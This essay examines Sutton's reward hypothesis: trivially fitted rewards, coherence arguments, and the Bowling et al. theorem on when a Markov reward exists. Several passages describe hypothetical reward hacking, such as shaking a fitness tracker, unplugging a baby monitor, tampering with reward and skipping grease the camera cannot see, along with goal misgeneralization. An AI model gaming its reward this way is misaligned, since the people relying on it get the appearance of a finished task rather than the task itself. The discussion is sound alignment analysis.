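In their book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton write that the world is full of quantities that could serve as rewards, including hunger, profit, exam results and energy consumption. A neural network could select and combine these to suit a user. If the user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and step count, and the user's reported satisfaction could adjust the formula over time. This proposal mixes all three arrangements, since the world provides the measurements, a program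 computes the number, and a person corrects it. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage at length to criticize it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Byrnes objects that the measurements are not the goal. An agent that maximizes the step count could strap the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A kitchen robot that is penalized whenever the baby monitor picks up crying could unplug the monitor. His objection leaves open whether some reward matches the couple's goal, but it shows that the most convenient signal may not.

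The arrangement also limits which goals a reward can express. A robot without a microphone can't compute a reward that depends on whether it is Monday or Tuesday, though the couple know which day it is and can press the button accordingly. For some goals, a designer could therefore supply a reward that the agent couldn't compute alone.

Amir and colleagues describe the reward hypothesis as a claim about a signal "furnished by the environment", and they doubt that it fits the inner drives of animals. Part of this disagreement is about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, since Sutton and Barto count the parts of the body that produce hunger as environment. Moving that boundary doesn't settle whether a single number can represent all of an animal's drives.

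Designers who choose a reward tend to build their own beliefs into it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want as means to something else. The couple might reward the robot for running the dishwasher because they believe that this is how plates get clean. If the dishwasher breaks and no longer cleans, they still want clean plates, but the reward is now wrong and the robot keeps running the machine. Such a reward lacks the flexibility that Abel and Ho regard as central to goals, because it fixes a belief about the world that the agent ought to be able to revise.

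### Pleasure, utility and value

Reward is easy to confuse with three other things. One is pleasure, which is a feeling. We can say that the kitchen robot receives a reward of 7 without supposing that it feels anything, and Sutton and Haas distinguished reward from pleasure even in people.

A utility is a number that economists assign to a whole outcome so that expected utility ranks gambles correctly. Suppose the worried parents assign 10 to Monday, 6 to Wednesday and 0 to Tuesday. They are then indifferent between a certain Wednesday and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of Monday and a 40 percent chance of Tuesday. Adding 5 to all three utilities changes none of their choices. Reward comes one step at a time, and the return plays the role of utility. Adding a constant to every reward, by contrast, can change the best plan, as it did in Alice's maze.

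In reinforcement learning, value is the expected return from a given situation onward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for a clean pan and nothing for the two steps before that, filling the sink and scrubbing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, before the robot fills the sink, and 9 once the sink is full. Filling the sink earns no reward, but it is worth doing because it leads to a situation with a higher value.

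Many agents choose their plans using a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong. Byrnes gives the example that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although the brain's reward system would respond to it strongly. In his terms, the drug rates high on the reward function but low on the learned value function, and people act on the value function. The example is less clear than he suggests, because addiction often brings years of misery, so a person who maximized lifetime reward might refuse the drug too. A better test would be a drug that guaranteed a lifetime of contentment. Someone who refused that would be pursuing something other than reward in Byrnes's sense.

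### Four demands behind "well thought of"

Abel and colleagues compare the reward hypothesis with the Church-Turing thesis, which connects the everyday idea of a step-by-step calculation to a precise mathematical model. Sutton's sentence is also partly informal, and making it precise requires deciding how strictly to read "well thought of".

The weakest demand is that a matching reward exists, and a stronger one is that somebody can compute it and write it down. If twenty dishes can each be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, too many to list a reward for each, so the designer needs a short rule. "Count the dirty dishes" is such a rule. But nobody knows how to program "would satisfy my mother", even if some assignment of numbers would match the mother's verdicts exactly.

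We can also require that an agent trained on the reward acquire the goal. This can fail even when the reward is right. Suppose the robot learns in a kitchen where all the clean surfaces are white, and its reward correctly tracks cleanliness. It may learn to make things white. In a new house with dark wooden counters, it might then scrub off the varnish. Byrnes calls this inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, and distinguishes it from outer misalignment, in which the reward itself reinforces behaviour the programmer didn't want.

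The last demand is that the agent itself aims at reward. One could test this by offering the robot a choice between a clean kitchen with no reward and a reward with no clean kitchen. If it reliably takes the reward, it is aiming at reward. An agent that meets this demand has not necessarily acquired the designer's goal, and the two aims may even conflict. The couple want a clean kitchen, but a robot that cares only about its reward would leave the kitchen dirty if that earned it more reward.

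### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants it?

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize its reward, so it is natural to suppose that training must produce an agent with that aim. It doesn't follow, as one can see from how a common type of training works. In a simple policy gradient method, the program updates the agent's settings, θ, after each action:

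$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the policy, α is a small step size, and G is the return that followed action *a* in state *s*. The last term is the change in the settings that would make the action more likely in that state, so a high return strengthens whatever led to the action. But G appears only in the update. The policy chooses its actions from *s* alone and need not contain a representation of reward.

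Suppose the robot puts plates away and earns a reward. The update strengthens the processing that was active as it did so, which probably concerned plates and cupboards. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had them. Training does select for agents that get high rewards, but this doesn't show that they aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, including clean surfaces. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim in life.

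Some theorems guarantee that a learning method finds the policy with the highest return, but they assume the agent tries every action often enough. A real robot may never try tampering with its reward. If it already cares about clean kitchens and understands its situation, it has a reason not to, since tampering could turn it into a robot that no longer cleans.

The main reply is that rewards in practice are imperfect, so training does distinguish the two aims. If the robot's camera can't see grease behind the stove, an agent that aims at reward will skip that spot and use the time elsewhere. It will outscore an agent that aims at cleanliness, so training will favour it. This advantage grows as the agent better understands how people score it. On this view, training is likely to produce an agent that cares about the task and not the reward only when the two match almost perfectly, which is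 rare. The comparison with evolution is also weak evidence, because much besides reward shapes human desires.

The reply is stronger for some agents than for others. A program that plans by searching for the highest predicted reward is built to aim at reward. A language model is trained on text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there, which weakens the original argument in its case. A small network that learns to balance a pole may have no such thoughts.

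Part of the dispute is verbal, because "the agent maximizes reward" can describe either the job of the learning algorithm, which is to find a policy with a high return, or the aim of the policy that results. The textbook statement is true in the first sense whether or not it is true in the second. Someone who uses Sutton's 2004 sentence to predict what a trained agent will do needs further evidence about that agent.

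### From the meanings to the readings

The five readings of the hypothesis combine these meanings in different ways.

| Reading | What counts as a goal | What counts as a reward | What "well thought of" requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Any behaviour, or any ranking of histories that meets the standard axioms | Any number, which may depend on the whole history | A matching reward exists | Nothing, once one accepts the terms |
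| Strict | Every goal of a stated kind, such as every set of acceptable policies | A Markov reward over fixed states | A matching reward exists for every such goal | One goal with no such reward |
| Conditional | A ranking of outcomes and lotteries | A Markov reward | A matching reward exists exactly when the ranking meets stated conditions | An error in the proof; sensible goals that fail the conditions would limit its reach |
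| Methodological | What a designer wants an agent to do | A number that someone can compute or supply | People can write the reward down, and training on it usually produces the intended behaviour | Persistent failure in practice, or a more useful language for goals |
| Descriptive | What a person or animal in fact pursues | A signal in the body or brain | The creature's choices maximize the total of that signal | Choices that no single running total explains |

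## Rewards that can be fitted to any behaviour

Critics who call the reward hypothesis trivial take a behaviour, however pointless, and write down a reward that the behaviour maximizes. If this can always be done, they argue, no observation could count against the hypothesis, so it is uninformative. The methods for constructing such rewards have different starting points, and some support the charge of triviality better than others.

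### Reward for following a policy

A designer can make any deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) optimal by giving the agent a reward of 1 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal because no agent can receive more than 1 per step. Over a hundred steps, an agent that follows the policy receives 100, and one that departs from it seven times receives 93. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the task, an agent that follows the policy receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and every departure reduces that total.

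The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives this recipe for policies that depend on the whole history in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If the policy depends only on the current state, so does the reward, which makes the reward Markov. A single policy of that kind therefore can't refute even the strict reading. A counterexample needs a stronger requirement, such as that the reward must make several policies optimal and no others.

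The recipe needs a correction when the task can end. Suppose the exit is five steps away and Alice's chosen policy is always to step toward it. She gives Bob a reward of 1 for each step that follows the policy, so going straight out earns 5. If Bob takes one step, steps back and repeats the first step, he earns 0 for stepping back and 1 for the repeat, and he leaves with 6. He does best by going back and forth forever. Alice can prevent this by giving 0 for each step that follows the policy and −1 for each step that doesn't. Going straight out then earns 0, and every other course earns less.

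The corrected reward identifies the best policy, but it still ranks the others only by how often they break the rule, so the rest of the ranking may be wrong. Suppose the couple's policy for their kitchen robot is to dry the glasses before the plates and to leave the blender off at night. Drying one plate too early then lowers the reward as much as running the blender for one step at two in the morning. In Abel and Ho's terms, the preference relation behind these numbers is "fewer departures are better", which isn't what the couple prefer.

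### A reward of zero

An even simpler choice is a reward that is always zero, which, as Abel and Herrmann noted, makes every policy optimal. This case arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the problem to reinforcement learning in 2000. One of its main difficulties is that infinitely many rewards can fit the same policy, the most trivial being the zero reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this solution degenerate and of no practical use, because it fits every other policy as well.

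Watching the agent doesn't rule out the zero reward. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, so it may happen to behave exactly like an agent that wants something. If Bob always walks to the same square, he might still have no preference about where he goes, although a high reward for that square is the more natural explanation.

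This problem arises because an agent that is indifferent between options can choose any of them and still be optimal. Researchers can add an assumption about how such an agent chooses. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, the agent is assumed to be noisily optimal, meaning that it favours better options but sometimes takes worse ones. In the simplest case, where only the agent's choices are random, the probability of a path is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its return.

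Suppose Bob can leave through a left door or a right door. If the left door gives a reward of 2 and the right door gives 0, he goes left about 88 percent of the time. If both give 0, he goes left half the time. Now suppose he goes left ten times in a row. The probability of that run is about 0.28 under the first pair of rewards and about 0.001 if both rewards are 0. The run is strong evidence against the zero rewards, but it doesn't rule them out.

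### Reward for the change in utility

The last recipe is the one behind the word "trivially" in the paper by Bowling and colleagues. It starts from a utility, which here is a number $u(h)$ for every history $h$. When an event $t$ follows the history $h$, the reward is the amount by which it changes the utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Over $n$ steps, the rewards add up to

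$$[u(h_1) - u(h_0)] + [u(h_2) - u(h_1)] + \dots + [u(h_n) - u(h_{n-1})] = u(h_n) - u(h_0),$$

because the utilities in between cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping. If the empty history $h_0$ has a utility of 0, the total is exactly the utility of what happened.

Suppose the robot serves drinks to a visiting aunt. Having nothing is worth 0 to her, a coffee 1 and a tea 2. After coffee she can't taste tea, so coffee followed by tea is still worth only 1. But she loves a coffee after her tea, and that order is worth 5. The recipe gives these rewards:

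| What the aunt drinks | Reward for the first drink | Reward for the second drink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 1 − 0 = 1 | none | 1 |
| Tea only | 2 − 0 = 2 | none | 2 |
| Coffee, then tea | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Tea, then coffee | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |

Tea earns 2 if she drinks it first and 0 if she drinks it after coffee, so whoever computes the reward has to know what she has already drunk. If each drink had a fixed reward and there were no discount, both orders would have the same total. A fixed discount factor doesn't solve this, because it would have to be 0 for tea to add nothing after coffee, and then coffee would add nothing after tea.

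The recipe also works when outcomes depend on chance. If the robot tosses a coin to decide the order, the expected total is the average of 1 and 5, which is 3, and this equals the expected utility. The recipe also works with a discount factor above 0, because a designer who may use the whole history can count the steps and enlarge each reward to cancel the discount. But with a factor of 0.9, she would have to multiply the fiftieth reward by about 175, and later rewards by even more.

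How much memory the recipe needs depends on the utility. For the aunt's preferences, it only needs to record whether she has already had a drink and which one. In general, according to Bowling and colleagues, the reward requires a complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have. This matters because Sutton's sentence is about a "received" signal, and an agent can't receive a number that nobody can compute.

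Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. If the robot chooses one of four actions each hour for sixteen hours, it has more than four billion possible sequences of actions. A robot that treats each sequence as a separate situation will almost never see the same one twice, so it can't learn from its earlier attempts.

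When the utility depends only on the present situation, however, the recipe is practical. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that searches inside a neural network for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for some behaviour of the network. The program removes connections one by one, and after each cut it has a score

$$\Phi(f, k) = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0, \tau - f),$$

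where $k$ of the $K$ candidate connections remain, $f$ measures how faithfully they explain the behaviour, and $\tau$ is the faithfulness that the researchers require. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of a small circuit and the penalty for an unfaithful one. The reward for a cut is the resulting change in the score.

Suppose $w$ is 1, $K$ is 100, $\lambda$ is 20 and $\tau$ is 0.9. Cutting a useless connection earns 0.01. A cut that lowers the faithfulness from 0.9 to 0.85 also earns 0.01 for the smaller circuit but loses 1 because the faithfulness is now 0.05 below $\tau$, so its reward is −0.99. Apart from a small penalty for cutting a connection that is already gone, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. The order of the cuts doesn't matter, so it doesn't need to be recorded.

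### Does the agent have anything left to work out?

The first recipe works only because the designer already has the policy. If Alice knows the way out of the maze, she can reward Bob for following it, but then he has no route to discover. Bowling and colleagues raise this objection to defining goals by behaviour. The agent's only remaining computation is to carry out the policy or express it in another form, and they think intelligence must involve more than that.

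Designers often know much less than the recipe requires. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) consider a user who understands the task only implicitly. They propose learning a reward function by interacting with the user and then training an agent on it. This reward is informative because people can often recognize a good result that they couldn't have produced, just as the aunt can tell whether her tea is good even if she has never made any.

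Fitting rewards to behaviour in this way also makes it too easy to count as a reward maximizer. A rock, for example, perfectly maximizes a reward of 1 for every moment it stays where it is. Sutton's remark that reward maximizers are intelligent "almost by definition" doesn't apply to rocks, because he was talking about a general ability to maximize reward, and a rock does badly when the reward is for moving.

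The zero reward gives the agent even less to do, because every action earns the same reward. The third recipe leaves a real task, since someone can know how much the aunt enjoys each sequence of drinks without knowing how to get those drinks to her. But the recipe starts from a utility, which exists only if her preferences meet certain conditions.

None of the recipes can make a randomized policy strictly better than every deterministic one. A randomized policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic policies, so its expected return is the average of theirs and can't be higher than the best of them. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between an afternoon worth 5 and one worth 1, it gets 3 on average, which is less than it would get by always choosing the 5. The designer can at most arrange a tie, as Alice could with Bob's two routes. So even with unlimited memory, a goal that strictly requires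 randomness has no matching reward, and if such goals count, the claim that every goal has a matching reward is false.

### The argument about coherence

Shah gave his version of the recipe in an argument about utility on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent should maximize expected utility, because otherwise some other strategy beats the one it follows. For example, a man might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and pay a cent for each swap he prefers. Starting with tea, he pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the same drink and three cents less. Some people concluded from such arguments that a highly intelligent AI system would have to pursue goals, perhaps dangerously.

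Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. For example, a robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it in fact makes, yet we wouldn't ordinarily say that it has a goal, and nobody can exploit it by offering it trades. He concluded that if observed behaviour is all we have, "the AI is an expected utility maximizer" is vacuous. The man with the drinks could also be maximizing utility, if he values a history in which he cycles through tea, coffee and juice at more than the three cents it costs him.

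Shah noted that the claim can become more interesting if utility depends on world states, or snapshots of the world at one moment. Suppose the twitching robot's arm is either up or down, and its reward depends only on the arm's position. If the reward is higher for "up", the robot should raise the arm and leave it there. If both positions give the same reward, twitching is optimal, but so is keeping still. No reward of this kind makes twitching better than keeping still.

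The restriction therefore gives the hypothesis some content, but it also excludes goals that people have. A conductor wants to move her arm in time with the music, and no single arm position will satisfy her. Shah accepts that a utility function over snapshots can't capture everything we care about, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have such a function.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence still matters, because a principle can make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. Two parked cars may look alike even though the couple in one are happy to sit there and the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably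 drive off once its couple agree.

Grace's other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership because that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes that justified the upgrade. An observer could excuse the program by supposing that it likes to agree to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change its behaviour. She expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because a less conflicted agent wastes less effort.

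Grace's reply answers the inference from "any behaviour is possible" to "we can predict nothing". Her predictions depend on the agent's actual preferences, so the reply doesn't make the fitted utility functions informative. She concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences, that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that people remain incoherent in some well-known cases. Her argument is most useful for the descriptive reading of the reward hypothesis, where one can ask whether a particular signal inside a creature guides what it does.

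### The same argument about people

Economists have long modelled people as maximizing something, and these models face the same difficulty. Vacslav Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who limited it to behaviour that results from the pursuit of wealth. Glukhov argues that it fails even for that behaviour. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and possibly a small loss, because most of the benefit of an invention goes to the rest of society. Many criminals would also earn more over their lives from legal work.

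One can defend the model by counting a sense of calling or personal fulfilment as part of the innovator's reward. Glukhov objects that we can then no longer identify what innovators maximize, or how they know they are maximizing it. This is a good objection to anyone who adds a new satisfaction to the reward each time a prediction fails. But his examples refute only the claim that people maximize money, and a wider reward might still fit them. He goes too far when he treats crime as a refutation of any single reward.

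An economist can add a sense of calling to the rewards in her model and still be able to test it, provided that she estimates how much the calling is worth and keeps to that estimate. Suppose she estimates from an inventor's past choices that his calling is worth €10,000 a year to him. If his circumstances and tastes stay the same, he should refuse a duller job that pays €5,000 more and accept an equally dull one that pays €15,000 more. If he does the reverse, her estimate is wrong. She could still invent a new reward to fit both choices, but she would have to admit that the old one had failed.

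### Usefulness without exclusion

A framework can be useful even if it rules nothing out. On its own, Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, is compatible with any path a planet might follow, because one can always calculate the force that would produce that path. It yields predictions when combined with a law about the forces, such as the law of gravity. Similarly, "the agent maximizes some reward" rules out very little until someone specifies the reward.

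Some specifications are also much better than others. In a maze of ten thousand squares, we can predict from a reward of −1 per step until the exit which way a well-trained Bob will go from every square, and what he will do if Alice blocks a passage. The recipe that rewards obedience needs a prescribed action for each square, and when Alice blocks the passage, she has to write a new list because the old one would still have Bob walk into the wall. The step penalty is a good description of his goal because it is short and still works when the maze changes.

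Ronny Fernandez defends talk of utility in a similar way in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Fernandez thinks the relevant question is whether modelling a system as a utility maximizer is a good idea. It usually isn't for the twitching robot, because the description "it twitches" is shorter and predicts just as much. Shah himself expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because that function would have to be fairly simple.

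Glukhov, too, grants that reward models have uses, and mentions work on voters, property rights and trading in financial markets. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, offers a weaker defence that appeals only to success. He reports the complaint that the hypothesis is circular, and answers that neural networks have always ended up performing tasks that critics called conceptually impossible. This answers people who say that such systems can't do something, but not the complaint about circularity, since a system's success at a task can't show that "every goal is a reward" means more than "every goal is a goal".

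Someone who defends the hypothesis only as a useful framework can't also use it to argue that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. That argument requires rewards that somebody can supply before anyone knows how to achieve the goal. A designer can do this for Go, because the rules determine who has won. Rewarding an agent for following the right policy would also give a correct reward for running a hospital well, but nobody could write that reward until somebody had worked out how to run the hospital.

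## A proof of when a scalar reward exists

A reward that may depend on the whole history can express any goal that has a utility, but an agent may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore asked which goals have a Markov reward, and they found an exact answer. Sutton's wording was too loose to prove or disprove, so they first defined each of its phrases.

### Turning the phrases into definitions

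The proof represents "goals and purposes" as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. This relation doesn't depend on the environment, so a courier can prefer a day with forty deliveries to one with thirty even if traffic makes both impossible. The environment only limits which lotteries her policies can produce.

These histories are finite, but a policy can run forever, so Bowling and colleagues compare policies by what each has produced after *n* steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some *n* onward, the lottery over its histories is always at least as good. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen from the first night and earns a reward of 1 a night. Another earns nothing for thirty nights while it learns where everything goes, then earns 2 a night. If only the total reward matters, the second robot catches up on the sixtieth night and stays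 ahead after that, so its policy is better.

Some pairs of policies never settle in this way. If one running total alternates between 2 and 0 while the other stays at 1, the lead changes at every step, so neither policy is better and they aren't equal either. Abel and Ho consider the rule natural but "just one choice", and a different rule could lead to a different theorem.

The "cumulative sum" becomes a sum with a discount that can vary. A transition, *t*, is one observation together with the action the agent takes. Each transition has a reward $r(t)$ and a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which applies to everything that comes after it. Three transitions in a row have the total

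$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

If every discount factor is the same, this is the usual return. A factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, as when a courier clocks off and nothing she does afterwards affects her pay. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary because Silviu Pitis had argued in 2019 that a single fixed one can't express every preference we might consider rational.

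"Well thought of" becomes a requirement about rankings. For any preference relation, there must be some $r$ and $\gamma$ that put all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order as the goal does. But the definition requires only that a matching reward exists.

### Four axioms and a bowl of fruit

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions, or axioms, under which ranking lotteries amounts to comparing their average values. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. A child might, for example, like apples best, bananas second and chocolate least.

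Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. She may be equally happy with an apple and a banana, but she can't have no view on how they compare.

Transitivity means that if she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, then she likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.

Independence requires that her preference between two lotteries not depend on the parts they share. Suppose she can flip one of two coins, both with the same chance of heads. The first gives an apple for heads and the second gives a banana, and both give chocolate for tails. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she must prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

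Continuity means that there is a break-even point. Some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, must be exactly as good as a banana.

Suppose she finds a banana exactly as good as a lottery that gives her an apple 60 percent of the time and chocolate otherwise. If we give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, the banana gets 0.6. If we then offer her a fair coin toss between an apple and a banana, independence lets us replace the banana with the lottery. She now gets an apple 80 percent of the time (50 percent directly and 30 percent through the lottery) and chocolate otherwise. The coin toss is therefore worth 0.8, which is also the average of 1 and 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when it matches the ranking by expected value of some utility.

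Economists at first found independence implausible. Bowling and colleagues defend it partly through a consequence they call sequential consistency, the principle that what is best after a given past shouldn't depend on pasts that could have happened but didn't. For example, once the coin has landed heads, the chocolate the child would have received for tails shouldn't affect whether she wants the apple. They admit that someone might reject independence, but they think this consequence is much harder to reject. This supports independence only partly, since a person could accept the consequence and still reject the axiom.

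### The fifth axiom and the theorem

The four axioms provide a utility for each history, but they don't guarantee a Markov reward. A ranking of lotteries contains information about how much better one outcome is than another, and Bowling and colleagues use this to state the missing condition. For example, A is better than B by as much as C is better than D exactly when a fair coin toss between A and D is as good as one between B and C. With an unfair coin, we can express "half as much" or "nine tenths as much".

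They call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. It requires each transition $t$ to have a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows, the fractions are probabilities, and ∼ means "is exactly as good as". The axiom means that if $t$ happens before two possible futures, it multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever those futures are. Suppose $t$ is a wait at a level crossing with a discount factor of 1, and a coin toss decides whether a courier has a good day or a bad one. Under the axiom, she doesn't care whether the wait comes at the start of the good day or the bad one.

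The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward and discount factors between 0 and 1 for which its utility obeys

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

A history is worth the reward for its first transition plus the discounted worth of the rest.

Let the empty history have utility 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ alone. In the fifth axiom, let A be the history $h$ and B the empty history. The two sides are equally good, so they have the same expected utility. Multiplying both by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives $u(t \cdot h) + 0$ on the left and $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ on the right, which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)u(h)$ is the same for every $h$, and rearranging gives the axiom.

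Bowling and colleagues also describe a procedure for building the reward from someone's preferences. It ranks every transition, both alone and twice in a row, and finds break-even points as we did for the banana. If a transition is worth 2 alone and 3 when it happens twice, the formula gives 3 = 2 + γ × 2, so its discount factor is 0.5. A transition worth 0 alone is also worth 0 twice, so we have to follow it with something else to find its discount factor. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions, which makes the procedure efficient in the mathematical sense. In practice there can be far too many transitions to compare, as with the arrangements of dishes in the kitchen.

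### Testing the theorem on coffee and tea

The theorem shows that no Markov reward fits the preferences of the aunt who drinks coffee and tea. Drinking nothing is worth 0 to her, coffee 1, tea 2, coffee followed by tea 1, and tea followed by coffee 5. The rewards have to be 1 for coffee and 2 for tea, because those are the utilities of each drink alone. Coffee followed by tea requires 1 = 1 + γ(coffee) × 2, so the discount factor after coffee is 0, which the theorem permits. Tea followed by coffee requires 5 = 2 + γ(tea) × 1, so the factor after tea is 3, which is outside the permitted range. Measuring her enjoyment in different units doesn't help, since doubling all five utilities still gives a factor of 3.

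The result in this case depends on the upper limit of 1. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had reached a formula of the same shape from a simpler condition, memorylessness, which means that putting the same event before two futures doesn't change which of them is better. The multiplier in that formula can exceed 1, and a factor of 3 after tea and 0 after coffee reproduces all five of the aunt's utilities. The same factors, however, would make a coffee after ten teas worth 118,097 to her. The limit prevents this runaway growth, but it restricts what counts as discounting and isn't a requirement of rationality, since it isn't irrational for the aunt to enjoy her coffee more after tea.

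### The agent's goal and the designer's goal

Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for an agent with its own goals. In that version, the agent must be able to read or compute the reward from its latest observation and action. They then extend the theorem to a designer who has the goal and supplies the reward. In this case, the preferences concern histories of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

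Suppose the robot serving the aunt can see only the current cup. A first coffee and a coffee after tea are then the same transition for the robot. Her nephew remembers what she has drunk, so they can be different transitions for him. He can set the reward for each drink to the change it makes in her utility, so a goal that has no Markov reward when the state is only the current cup can have one when the state includes her earlier drinks.

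The robot, however, receives 1 for some coffees and 3 for others that look the same. The reward is Markov for the nephew but not for the robot, which needs its own memory to learn why the rewards differ.

Discounting creates a similar burden in the designer's version, where the designer has to keep track of the accumulated discount. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount before sending the reward, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. If a courier's fee is €4 and the discount factor is 0.9 at every step, she receives €4 for a delivery at the first step and about €1.39 for the same delivery at the eleventh.

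The fifth axiom is easier to satisfy when a designer's observations contain more information. If each observation included a full record of the past, the conditional reading would be hardly more informative than the trivial one.

### How much the theorem settles

Bowling and colleagues wanted to "fully settle" the hypothesis, and within their definitions they did. They proved that a preference relation has a suitable reward if and only if it satisfies the five axioms. This strongly supports the conditional reading, but it doesn't show that everything people call a goal satisfies the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh equate "goals and purposes" with rational preferences, and Bowling and colleagues presume that all goals "can be rationally expressed".

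That presumption is easier to defend for the first four axioms than for the fifth, which reasonable people can violate when they act together. Suppose a couple make decisions by adding their utilities, and each of them alone satisfies all five axioms. He values tomorrow's benefits at half of today's, and she values them at nine tenths. A plan worth 10 to him and nothing to her ties with a plan worth 10 to her and nothing to him. If both plans start a day later, the first is worth 5 and the second 9, so the couple now prefer the second. This violates the fifth axiom, which allows a delay only to multiply the difference between the plans. That difference was zero, so the plans should still tie. If the couple's joint reward ignores the past, the plans tie again the next morning, and the couple may drop the one they had chosen.

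*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows more generally that combining objectives with different time preferences consistently may require a reward that keeps track of the past, even if each objective has a Markov reward. This matters for the hypothesis because many ordinary goals combine several objectives.

Using one fixed discount factor requires a stricter condition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to that case, for preferences over returns. Given the first four axioms, the adapted axiom holds exactly when multiplying a return by the discount factor reduces its utility by a proportion that is the same for every return. The preferences of a courier who wants to earn up to €100 a day and has no use for more don't meet this condition. With a discount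 factor of 0.9, €50 becomes €45 and loses a tenth of its utility to her, but €200 becomes €180 and loses none.

### Values that resist comparison

Abel and colleagues object to completeness because anyone who writes down a scalar reward assumes that no two experiences are incomparable or incommensurable. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice are incomparable, and a designer who shares that view can't express it in a reward. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, using justice and mercy as their example, and note that economists have developed versions of utility theory without completeness.

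According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers reserve the word "incommensurable" for things that we can rank without being able to measure how much better one is than another. Preferences over such things can still violate completeness, because the axiom also covers lotteries. Suppose a woman ranks a walk on the beach above breakfast and breakfast above queueing at the bank, but can't say by how much. Completeness requires her to compare breakfast with a 59 percent chance of the walk and a 41 percent chance of the queue. Making all such comparisons would give her the measure she lacks, so if she can't make them, she violates completeness.

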